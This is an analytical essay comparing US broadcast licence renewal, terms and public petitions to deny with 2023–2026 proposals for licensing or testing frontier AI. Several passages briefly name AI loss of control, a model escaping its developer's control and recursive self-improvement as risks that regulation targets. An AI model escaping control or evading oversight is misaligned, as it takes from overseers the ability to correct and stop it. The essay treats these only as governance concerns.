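# Broadcast Licence Renewal and Public Petitions to Deny as a Model for Licensing Frontier AI

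## Broadcast licences and the debate over licensing frontier AI

A radio or television station in the United States needs a licence to broadcast from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which Congress created in 1934 to regulate communication by wire and radio. The FCC has up to five commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. A broadcast licence lasts for a fixed number of years, and the licensee must apply to renew it for another term. The FCC may grant renewal only if it finds that the station has served the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Members of the public who think it has not may oppose the application.

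Since 2023, politicians, analysts and AI companies have argued over whether the government should license frontier AI systems too. A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, together with the product built on it. Unlike most other licensing schemes, broadcasting has some ninety years of experience with licences that expire and with outsiders who try to stop their renewal. How useful that experience is for AI depends mainly on whether outsiders could be a real check on a developer who knows far more than they do.

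### Why stations hold licences

Broadcast licensing began as a way to prevent interference. Stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, and in the mid-1920s many did, because federal officials lacked the legal power to refuse a licence or hold a station to its assigned frequency. Congress gave that power to a new commission in 1927 and transferred it to the FCC in 1934. The underlying problem was economic, because more people wanted to broadcast than the usable spectrum could hold. Someone had to choose among them, and Congress told the FCC to do so based on what would serve the public.

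Because frequencies are scarce, the law came to treat a broadcast licensee as a kind of trustee. A station has temporary use of a frequency, a public resource it does not own and from which the government excludes everyone else. In return, it has obligations to its listeners. The Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), when it upheld the fairness doctrine, a since-abandoned rule that required stations to cover public issues and air opposing views on them. The trustee idea also explains why listeners have a role in licensing cases, since a trustee answers to the people for whom it holds the trust.

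A licensee applies for renewal some months before its licence expires. The FCC gives public notice of the application and allows a period for responses. A challenger may then file a petition to deny, a formal request, backed by sworn statements, that the FCC refuse the renewal. It may instead send an informal objection, which is simpler but carries fewer procedural rights. The licensee answers in writing. The FCC's staff or the commissioners themselves then renew the licence, renew it with conditions or for a shorter term, or send the application to a trial-type hearing before an administrative judge. The FCC usually refuses a renewal outright only after such a hearing. A challenger or licensee that loses before the staff can ask the commissioners to review the decision, and can then appeal to the federal court of appeals in Washington.

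A regulator can ignore a complaint about a station for years, but when the licence expires, the licensee has to apply for renewal and the FCC has to make a decision. A challenger who files on time and in proper form gets a ruling with reasons, though perhaps never a favourable one. Without the expiry date, the challenger might not get a ruling at all.

### What a licence for a frontier AI system would permit

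Licensing an activity means forbidding it to anyone who lacks permission. Liability rules instead let a company act without permission but make it pay for any harm it causes, while disclosure rules let it act as it likes but require it to publish what it did. An AI licence would need to specify which of several possible activities requires permission.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, found three places where the government could put the requirement. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, divided the making of a frontier system into the assembly of a large cluster of specialised chips, the training of the model on that cluster, and the deployment of the trained model to users. His worked example was the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, OpenAI would need a second licence to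 train a model in them, and once the model existed OpenAI would apply for a third to release it to customers. A regime could also use a single licence, granted before development starts and kept only as long as the developer meets its conditions, or could license deployment alone while asking at that point how the developer had trained the model. (Whether the licence should attach to each model or to the company is a separate choice, with large effects on how long it could sensibly last.)

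Before training, a regulator would have no model to test, so it would have to base its decision on the developer's security, plans and record. Evaluators can test a trained model for dangerous abilities before it is deployed. But as Smith pointed out, a licence for deployment alone comes too late for some risks, because a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster during training.

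Using one model to build the next has become another prominent candidate for licensing in 2026. Developers now use their own models for much of their research, and the worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with less and less human involvement. A developer could do this without releasing anything to the public, so a deployment licence would not cover it unless the law also counted use inside the company as deployment.

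The comparison with broadcasting is strained when it comes to public monitoring. A station's licensed activity is public by nature, so anybody with a receiver can listen for a month and write down what they hear. The public can monitor a released chatbot in a somewhat similar way, but not a training run or a model helping to develop its successor inside a laboratory.

### From licences to vetoes, 2023 to 2026

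Licensing became a serious proposal in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Tom Wheeler, the chairman of the FCC from 2013 to 2017, later used those words as the starting point for his criticism in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar call soon after Altman. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework centred on licensing advanced models. Their short outline set no term for the licence, but tied it to continuing duties such as risk management and incident reporting, and proposed that people harmed by an AI system should be able to sue.

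Congress enacted neither idea, and for two years the debate moved to disclosure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was among the companies that preferred it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too unclear for anyone to write binding rules that would address them, so it was better to make developers publish their safety procedures and test results, and to legislate once the evidence was in. The company supported disclosure laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

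The federal debate then revived quickly, and four plans came out in the first ten days of June 2026. President Trump signed an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which provides for a voluntary review of new models before release. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Anthropic followed with a testing plan.

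Unlike the executive order, OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluation before release compulsory. The evaluator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models by agreement with developers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) criticised this arrangement because CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The safeguard therefore depends on CAISI having enough staff and equipment to finish in time. OpenAI also proposed yearly independent audits and public safety reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets. Khan objected that the developer would write its own safety framework, write the report and choose the redactions, while the audit would test only whether the company had kept to its own framework. Khan suggested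 filing the complete report with a regulator and having someone adjudicate disputed redactions. Outsiders still could not read the full report, but the developer would no longer be the sole judge of what they could read.

Anthropic based its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Under the plan in Amodei's June essay, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favouritism in the use of this power, a request relevant to Anthropic itself,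 whose models the government restricted that same month.

In Congress, the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act would have required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft's three-year time limit applied to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, so it restricted the states rather than the developers. In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its main duties, which grow with the size of the developer, are risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan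 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that by mid-September none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

In July 2026 the administration was also considering a different kind of regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms fund and that polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* traced the plan to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and reported that much of it was undecided, including what tests the body would run and who would fund it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a more detailed version that week. Under his proposal, a board of independent technical experts would review models,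 industry would pay for the staff and computing power, and government agencies and national laboratories would help write the tests. Neither version provides for anyone to represent the models' users or bystanders.

In September, the White House produced an accord that six AI companies signed. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

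In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, and it is the most instructive of all these texts to compare with broadcasting. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) said that the Commerce Department could stop a model only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. It added that developers could pay the evaluators who periodically assessed them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explained that Commerce would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question afresh, owe no deference to the department or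 the evaluators, and weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The Anthropic draft reverses the burden that applies in a broadcast renewal. A broadcaster must apply for another term, and the FCC can grant it only after finding in the broadcaster's favour. Under the draft, the developer does not have to apply for anything, and the government must present a detailed case and persuade a judge. The draft may not be Anthropic's final position. The company's head of federal affairs described it as a translation of the June plan into legislative language that left out some of what the company would like to see in law, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced and criticised in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

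Amodei's position had hardened by then. In September he had called on the industry to slow the rate at which models improve, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), based on five principles. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations licensed by the government, would test the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. After completing a much stronger model, companies would have to wait before using it to build the next one. Finally, government would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

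The outline also includes a power to block training and internal use as well as commercial release, which is wider than anything in the October draft. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's condition on that power, a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supported the power but doubted the condition, arguing that the science of risk assessment is too weak for any procedure to spare officials contested judgements. That seems right, and it matters for public challenge because outside parties might have something to contribute to such judgements.

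The waiting period is the closest any developer has come to proposing a requirement for permission before the next model. Amodei suggested an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. However, the developer may proceed when the period ends unless somebody stops it, whereas a broadcaster must obtain a decision when its licence term ends. Lifland estimated that such a period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months.

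None of these proposals, as their backers or the press have described them, includes an expiry date for a developer's permission, a test for renewing it, or a right for members of the public to oppose it. The table gives the closest substitute in each case.

| Proposal | Main government power | Closest thing to expiry and renewal | Closest thing to public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing agency, May 2023 | Refuse or withdraw a licence | Withdrawal if the developer breaks the rules | None |
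| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | License advanced models | Continuing licence conditions | Lawsuits after harm |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary review before release | None | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Compulsory evaluation, no power to block | Yearly audit | Published safety reports; liability for severe harm |
| Anthropic's testing plan, June 2026 | Block or reverse a release | None | None |
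| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Require audits and incident reports | Continuing assessments | Disclosure rules |
| FINRA-style regulator, July 2026 | Vet models; details undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None; voluntary | Internal and external audits | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Ask a court to block a model | Periodic evaluations | None |
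| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Block training, internal use or release | New risk assessment for each model | Disclosure of serious incidents; lawsuits after harm |

The recurring audits in the third column differ from licence renewals because a developer with a bad audit finding keeps its authority to operate until an official decides to act, whereas at renewal the regulator must decide whether the developer keeps that authority. Lawsuits and disclosure rules are worth having, but they do not amount to a petition to deny. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as insisting that compliance with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, but a liability lawsuit can be brought only after an injury.

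The proposed licence holder has also changed. In 2023 it was the developer. According to Hashim, the FRONTIER Act would instead license the organisations that test developers' models, and Amodei's November outline would do the same. Developers would be free to act unless somebody blocked them. By late 2026, then, the main federal proposals no longer required developers to hold a licence as a broadcast station does, and kept at most a power to block them.

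The outlook for any of them is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the president to veto whatever passes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may have seen enough of the consequences of inaction to cooperate. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's outline was poorly received outside Anthropic.

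### Wheeler's case against licences, and the case for them

Wheeler's objection deserves particular attention because he ran the agency, which by his count oversees more than three million licences for everything from television to amateur radio. In the Brookings essay, he argued that a licence is primarily a means of exclusion, protecting companies that have one from those that do not. He said the protected companies grow rich, then politically strong, and use that strength to shed the duties that came with the licence. His example was broadcasting, where the government once expected licences to secure diversity of voices, competition and fairness as well as clear reception, and the industry got those expectations weakened or removed over the years. Wheeler expected the same result if Altman's agency licensed a handful of large developers.

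This is testimony from experience, not a measurement, and it doesn't establish what caused the damage. Exclusion may inevitably create this kind of power. Or the fault may have been in renewal, and licensees who faced a serious chance of losing their stations would have kept to their duties. Wheeler did not separate the two explanations, but the difference matters for AI. If exclusion was the cause, even a carefully designed renewal test would not help much. If the fault was in renewal, AI licences without a credible renewal process should be avoided, and a bare veto with no recurring decision might be even worse.

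He also argued that licensing would suffer from leakage because, unlike airwaves, AI models are not scarce, and anyone can download an open model and alter it. He compared the result to pirate radio. During his chairmanship the FCC shut down a station run from the attic of a Brooklyn tenement with an ordinary laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter, and he thought "pirate AI" would be easier still. In support, he cited a leaked Google email whose author believed that one person with a "beefy laptop" could now do work that had once taken a whole research organisation.

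A laptop is no longer a good picture of how frontier AI is built. Smith described a frontier system as starting with a cluster of thousands of leading chips, which gives a licensing authority something physical and scarce to control. But the leakage argument still applies to developers abroad. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that, as Claims Journal reported, rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. An American agency could refuse Moonshot a licence to sell in the United States, but it could hardly license Moonshot's training runs. Pirate stations matter little to broadcast licensing because their signals are weak. Similar tolerance of unlicensed AI models would be reasonable only while they stayed well behind licensed ones.

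Wheeler still wanted government to regulate AI. He called Altman's proposal two-thirds of the right idea because he supported its standards of behaviour and an expert federal agency to enforce them. He wanted the standards to apply to everybody and to govern effects rather than designs. His example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a faint radio signal and therefore had to meet FCC limits on interference. The FCC could enforce those limits without telling the manufacturer how to build the toy or choosing which company could make one. Similarly, using AI to commit fraud is fraud whether the model is large or small. Government, industry and civil society would write the standards together, and the agency would approve and enforce them.

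This may not avoid the problem Wheeler saw in licensing. An agency that keeps revising its standards in consultation with industry gives the industry repeated chances to influence them. Khan made this point about the "adaptive" institutions in OpenAI's blueprint, arguing that the party with the most technical knowledge has the most influence on each revision. Khan's answer was ordinary American administrative law, which requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments from anyone and give reasons for its decision. OpenAI had left these requirements out. Wheeler wanted the people whom AI affects to have a voice through their government, but he did not propose that they appear as parties against a particular company.

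The case for licences depends on the kind of harm expected. Effects-based standards suit harms that people can detect and trace to a culprit, and that a penalty can deter. Smith was concerned with harms such as a hostile state obtaining a stolen model, or a system helping somebody make a biological weapon, for which a rule that applies only after the harm is of little use. A licence lets the regulator set conditions on security and testing while the developer still wants its approval. Smith also stressed that developers keep discovering new abilities and flaws in models after release, so he wanted licences to require continuous testing and monitoring of deployed systems. His reasoning supports repeated review, which renewal provides, though he did not propose an expiry date or any role for public challengers.

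Events since early 2024 have favoured Smith's premise over Wheeler's. Wheeler set aside what he called the hypothetical apocalypse to focus on nearer concerns like fraud and discrimination. By June 2026 Amodei could point to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattack had alarmed banks and governments, as proof that a single model can be a matter of national security. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were by then asking for compulsory evaluation before release. Developers have their own interests in asking for this, including the barrier it may raise against smaller rivals, and Smith warned that clumsy licensing rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies. There is now little dispute between the two largest industry proposals over the need for some control in advance, but they differ on whether the government may block a release.

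But the case for control in advance does not by itself justify the broadcast form of licensing. A station needs a licence because it uses a scarce public resource, which a developer training a model on its own chips does not. The reason for licensing AI is danger, which is why Amodei compared it to aircraft rather than television. This difference affects who gets heard. Certifying an aircraft is a technical finding, and the process has no counterpart to the petition to deny. Renewing a station's licence requires a judgement about the public interest, on which listeners can claim to know something that engineers do not. If an AI licence depended only on whether a model was safe in four technical areas, outsiders could contribute little except evidence, most of which the developer would hold. Smith doubted that the federal government had enough expertise in machine learning to write and run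 the rules, and a citizens' group contesting a licence would have even less.

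## How long a licence lasts and what it covers

The length of a broadcast licence determines how often challengers can contest its renewal. Over 24 years, a station renews eight times under a three-year term but only three times under the eight-year term now in force. Congress and the regulators have repeatedly lengthened the ordinary term, for reasons that apply much better to broadcasting than to AI.

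### From three months to eight years

The Radio Act of 1927 allowed licences of up to three years, as the court noted in *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1929), and Congress kept that limit in 1934. For a long time, though, regulators issued much shorter licences. Broadcasters' first licences lasted three months, and through most of the 1930s they had to renew every six months. In December 1931 the trade magazine *Broadcasting* carried the industry's complaint that short licences kept conditions unsettled and that three-year licences would improve service and business. The FCC proposed one-year licences in April 1939, according to NAB (1939), the broadcasters' trade association. By 1946 it had extended the term to two years and then to three, according to *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946), an American Historical Association pamphlet for soldiers.

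In March 1973 the White House asked Congress to extend broadcast licences from three years to five. Clay Whitehead, who directed its Office of Telecommunications Policy (1973), wrote that three years had been a reasonable precaution in 1934 for "a new and untested broadcast industry". He argued that a mature industry needed stability and more time to study its community and plan its service. He was slightly wrong about the history, since stations in 1934 were renewing every six months. But his principle that a new industry should have shorter licences is sensible, and if it holds for AI, the first licences should be very short.

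Whitehead also expected longer terms to improve scrutiny, since the FCC would handle about 1,600 renewals a year instead of 2,700. The House raised the proposed term to five years in 1974, according to the same office's *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal*, but the three-year limit stayed in the law until 1981. That year the FCC also replaced its long renewal form with a five-question postcard for all but a sample of stations. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the postcard in *Black Citizens for a Fair Media v. Federal Communications Commission* (1983). The FCC therefore had fewer renewals to review, but it also asked most stations for less information at each one.

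The Senate had wanted to go further in 1981 and give radio stations licences that never expired, an idea similar to a 1979 House proposal to abolish fixed terms. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained in *Packwood Maneuver* that Senator Robert Packwood had attached the plan to a budget bill without holding hearings. Negotiators from the two houses settled on seven years for radio and five for television. In their report on the *Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1981* (1981), they explained that radio had more competition and that longer terms would save stations and the FCC money. They conceded that periodic review "occasionally brings to light" misconduct that might otherwise go unnoticed, but thought the FCC usually learned of the most serious failings through complaints during the term, which anyone could still make.

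In 1996, Congress raised the limit to eight years for both radio and television, after a House committee had seen no reason for radio to have longer terms. In *Broadcast License Terms* (1997), the FCC adopted the full eight years as the normal term. NBC and other supporters had argued that longer terms would encourage investment and give stations time to try new kinds of programming. Two public-interest groups, the Media Access Project and the Center for Media Education, replied that these benefits were hypothetical and that the public would lose opportunities to review a station's performance. The FCC had no measurements to settle the point. It adopted the longer terms because Congress wanted them and they would reduce paperwork, and said the groups could raise the issue again if experience proved them right.

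In the same order, the FCC kept experimental stations on one-year licences because of their "tentative nature and limited purpose". Its predecessor, the Federal Radio Commission (1929), had set the same term for them in May 1929. While ordinary terms grew to eight years, regulators still wanted to review annually the technology they did not yet understand. The one-year experimental licence is a better precedent for frontier AI than the ordinary broadcast term.

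### Operating on an expired licence

A station stays on the air if its licence expires during a renewal dispute, because section 307(c) of the Communications Act requires the FCC to keep the licence in effect until it reaches a final decision. Congress added this rule in 1952 and extended it in 2004 to cover court appeals, according to the notes in *47 U.S.C.A. § 307*. The same notes describe a 1976 ruling that the statutory limit applies only to the term the FCC may grant, so a disputed licence can remain in effect beyond that limit.

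Without this rule, a challenger with a weak case could take a station off the air just by filing, and listeners would lose their service before anyone had proved anything. Broadcasters made a similar objection in 1930, when the radio commission wanted the power to suspend a station for up to 30 days.

But under this rule, delay helps the licensee. In a case that reached the appeals court in 1988, the FCC had spent five years on one television renewal, considering how much weight to give the station's broadcasts of obscene material. The court called the delay undesirably long but would not order the FCC to decide. Five years was a full television term at the time, so the licensee had in effect received an extra term without winning its case.

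A pending challenge still burdens the licensee by putting renewal in doubt. *The Recognition of Legitimate Renewal Expectancies in Broadcast Licensing* (Gold, 1980) reports that the FCC has long believed such doubt discourages investment and pushes owners towards short-term profit. The doubt gives a challenger some leverage, even if the station keeps broadcasting and earning money while the challenge is pending.

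For AI, the same rule would favour the licensee even more, because a model can become obsolete before the dispute ends. A five-year contest that began when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 would end in September 2029, when a refusal would be worth almost nothing to the challenger. But the argument for continued operation is weaker for a model that nobody uses yet. A law could let a developer keep its existing product running during a dispute but make the successor wait. Delay would then hurt the developer, and rivals might file challenges purely to cause it, so the regulator would need a deadline of weeks or a few months.

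### A station, a model, a product or a company

A broadcast licence covers one station, transmitting on an assigned frequency at a set power to a particular area. A company with twenty stations holds twenty licences and can lose one while keeping the rest. The FCC does not approve the station's daily programmes in advance, and the things it does license usually change little over the term. Networks do not need a licence to operate as networks, and the American Historical Association pamphlet noted that the FCC could regulate them only through the stations that carried their programmes. A licensing scheme can therefore fail to cover the company that makes many of the important decisions.

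Licensing each version of an AI model, as a broadcast regulator licenses each station, would let the regulator approve what evaluators had tested, but it would be hard to say where one version ends and the next begins. Developers fine-tune models (train them further for particular purposes), combine them, and add software that lets them use tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that a strict definition of a new model would catch trivial changes, while a looser one could miss dangerous ones. Developers will also often retire a version before its licence comes up for renewal. The regulator would then make a series of first-time approvals, and challengers would have no record of the licensee's conduct to use against it.

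A deployed product lasts longer than the models inside it. ChatGPT has kept its name since 2022 while OpenAI has replaced its models many times, so users can build up a record of how it behaves, much as listeners can with a station. But a licence for the product would not cover a model that the developer uses only internally, and it leaves open how much a developer may change before it needs fresh approval. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, would require developers to get an application licence for each use of a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if a new submission was "substantially similar" to an existing one and involved no significant upgrade in capability. This would save a lot of paperwork, but it would also make the size of the upgrade the most important question in the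 process, and the developer would hold most of the evidence on it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan preferred to regulate the developer. They suggested that a law might apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development, which in their view is easier to track than the properties of models. They took no position on whether such companies should need licences. Their strongest argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or use several models together in a way that is riskier than using each alone. A licence for the developer could cover all of this, and would last long enough for the company to build up a record. The drawback is that refusing to renew a developer's licence could cut off hundreds of millions of users, whereas refusing to renew a broadcaster's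 closes one station. Few regulators would be willing to do that to a developer, so they would need smaller sanctions, such as a shorter term or a ban on particular releases.

ControlAI would also require a licence to train any model above 10^25 calculations, and another to run a large data centre. Its outline gives none of the three licences an expiry date. Broadcasters also need approval in steps, with a construction permit before they build a station and an operating licence afterwards. Gold noted that the FCC generally grants the operating licence summarily once the station exists. This works for a transmitter because engineers can predict its behaviour from the plans. An AI regulator would learn the important information after training, so it would have to scrutinise the second step at least as closely as the first. It would be under pressure to be more lenient at that step, because the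 developer would already have spent most of the money.

### Three terms beside one developer's releases

OpenAI's history of releasing language models is long enough to compare with all three licence terms. Its main releases to the end of 2025 were GPT-1 (June 2018), GPT-2 (February 2019), GPT-3 (June 2020), GPT-3.5 (November 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), o1 (September 2024), GPT-4.5 (February 2025), GPT-4.1 and o3 (both April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The table assumes that OpenAI held a licence expiring on 31 December 2025.

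| Length of term | Start of term | Newest main model at the start | Main models released during the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 January 2025 | o1 | 6 |
| Three years | 1 January 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 10 |
| Eight years | 1 January 2018 | None | 14 |

The eight-year licence would have begun five months before the first GPT model existed, and the regulator would not have had to review the licence again until after GPT-5.2. Even the one-year licence would have covered six versions, or one every two months. The count excludes smaller, specialised and open-weight versions, which would raise it considerably. For example, it omits o1-mini, which Ball and Ramakrishnan cited as a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding.

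ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar environments that people can solve, is a better measure of how much models change than a count of their versions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A one-year licence granted in March would still have had four months to run. The test does not measure danger, so a higher score does not prove that a model is less safe. But a regulator that had judged a developer in March by what its models could do would have known little about what the developer's models could do by November.

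### Renewal without a calendar

If one year is too long, a law could instead require renewal whenever a developer releases a new model. On the count above, OpenAI would have gone through six renewals in 2025. The regulator might cope, but citizens' groups would struggle to prepare six challenges a year to products whose release dates the company keeps secret. Broadcast challengers know the expiry date years ahead because an FCC rule sets it by state. Television licences in Maryland, for example, expired on 1 October 2012 and expire every eight years after that. A developer could also avoid renewal by calling a new model an update.

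A capability threshold would require renewal only for the changes that matter most, such as a model becoming able to carry out a serious cyberattack. But Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that this gives developers a reason not to investigate what their models can do, since finding such an ability would trigger the obligation. A threshold based on computing power avoids that problem but can miss capable small models. They judged that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 calculations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

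Incidents are the trigger outsiders could use most easily, because an incident can produce evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's own tests. The 1981 negotiators believed that complaints reveal the worst failings, which supports this approach. For AI, though, the first serious incident may be the harm that licensing was supposed to prevent, and companies would have a reason to hide smaller ones. Someone must also decide which incidents count. The FCC can already order an early renewal, and its 2026 order against ABC's stations shows that officials may choose the timing for their own reasons.

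A fixed date is crude, but neither the licensee nor an official can choose it to suit themselves. The best arrangement for AI is probably yearly renewal for the developer, with an extra review before any release that greatly increases capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested something similar for disclosure, with reports at regular intervals and before major decisions, whatever the company calls them. If a bad definition or a hidden test result prevents the extra review, the developer must still go through the yearly renewal.

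### What an expiry date adds to revocation

An expiry date can matter even though the FCC can revoke a licence mid-term, because revocation and renewal place the burden of proof on different parties. To revoke a licence under section 312 of the Communications Act, the FCC must order the licensee to show why it should keep the licence, and must offer a hearing in which the FCC carries the burden of proof. In a renewal hearing, the licensee ordinarily carries it. When the evidence is incomplete, as it often will be for AI, who carries the burden may decide the outcome.

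The renewal date also affects behaviour before it arrives. Whitehead warned in 1973 that having to ask permission to stay in business influences a licensee throughout the term, and that a broadcaster anxious about renewal might shape its programmes to please the government. The same anxiety could be useful if it persuaded an AI developer to spend another month on safety tests.

The rule on continued operation partly offsets this advantage. If the FCC does nothing, a station keeps broadcasting whether or not its licence has expired. The expiry date obliges the FCC to decide, but the 1988 case showed that courts may tolerate years of delay. If an AI law copied the expiry date without adding a deadline for the decision, the developer would be nearly as secure as under a law that relied on revocation.

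A renewal date doesn't guarantee a close review either. When the FCC defended its postcard form, it said that petitions, objections and complaints from the public had been its best means of learning about violations. The D.C. Circuit accepted this and added that the FCC could treat public silence as some evidence that a station had followed the rules. That inference is fairly reasonable for a station, but it would be much weaker for an AI developer, since the public may be silent only because it doesn't know what the company has done.

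## The standard for renewal and the conditions attached

Section 309(k) of the Communications Act contains the test that a station must pass to keep its licence. Congress added it in 1996, and govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 309* gives the text. The FCC "shall grant" a renewal if it makes three findings about the station's preceding term:

- the station served the public interest, convenience and necessity;
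- the licensee committed no serious violations of the Act or the FCC's rules;
- the licensee committed no other violations that together amount to a pattern of abuse.

The findings about violations depend on written rules, so a licensee has some idea in advance of what would count against it, although the section does not define "serious" or "a pattern of abuse". The finding about the public interest depends on the FCC's opinion of the station's service. The FCC judges each station separately on its record during the term that is ending, not on the licensee's plans for the next one.

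If the licensee fails any part of the test, the FCC can still renew the licence for a shorter term or on conditions. GAO's *Selected FCC Regulatory Policies* (1979), a study by Congress's audit office, gives the example of requiring annual reports on a station's progress in correcting its employment practices. To refuse renewal, the FCC must give the licensee notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and find that no mitigating factors justify a lesser sanction. It may accept other applications for the frequency only after refusing renewal. Until then, the law forbids it to consider whether someone else would serve the public better.

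### What counted as the public interest

Chamberlin (1982), in *Lessons in Regulating Information Flow*, traced the phrase "public interest, convenience, or necessity" mainly to public-utility law and found that Congress never defined it. At first the standard was partly comparative. In 1928 the Federal Radio Commission was short of frequencies, so it favoured the stations that served the public best and refused licences to 62 others. In 1929 it said it also expected every station to offer a well-rounded schedule, with news, religion, education and discussion of public questions as well as entertainment.

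The FCC did little to enforce this after it took over in 1934. It renewed licences in batches without looking at programmes, until Commissioner Clifford Durr began abstaining from the votes in the early 1940s because he could not tell whether the stations had served the public. Durr and his staff then found things in the files that worried the other commissioners too. In 1946 they issued the Blue Book, a policy statement that said they would compare each station's promises with its performance. Broadcasters and members of Congress objected so strongly that the FCC soon gave up.

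The FCC tried again, more gently, in 1960. It listed fourteen kinds of programme that a station would usually need, from children's programmes to market reports, but left the choice to licensees. It asked them to make a "diligent, positive and continuing effort" to discover and meet their communities' needs. In 1971 it turned this into a procedure called ascertainment. An applicant had to work out the racial, ethnic and economic make-up of its community, consult leaders of the main groups, survey the general public, list the problems that people raised, and propose programmes about some of them. Some stations had reported that their communities needed more country music, so the FCC had to explain that it meant problems like poor schools and roads.

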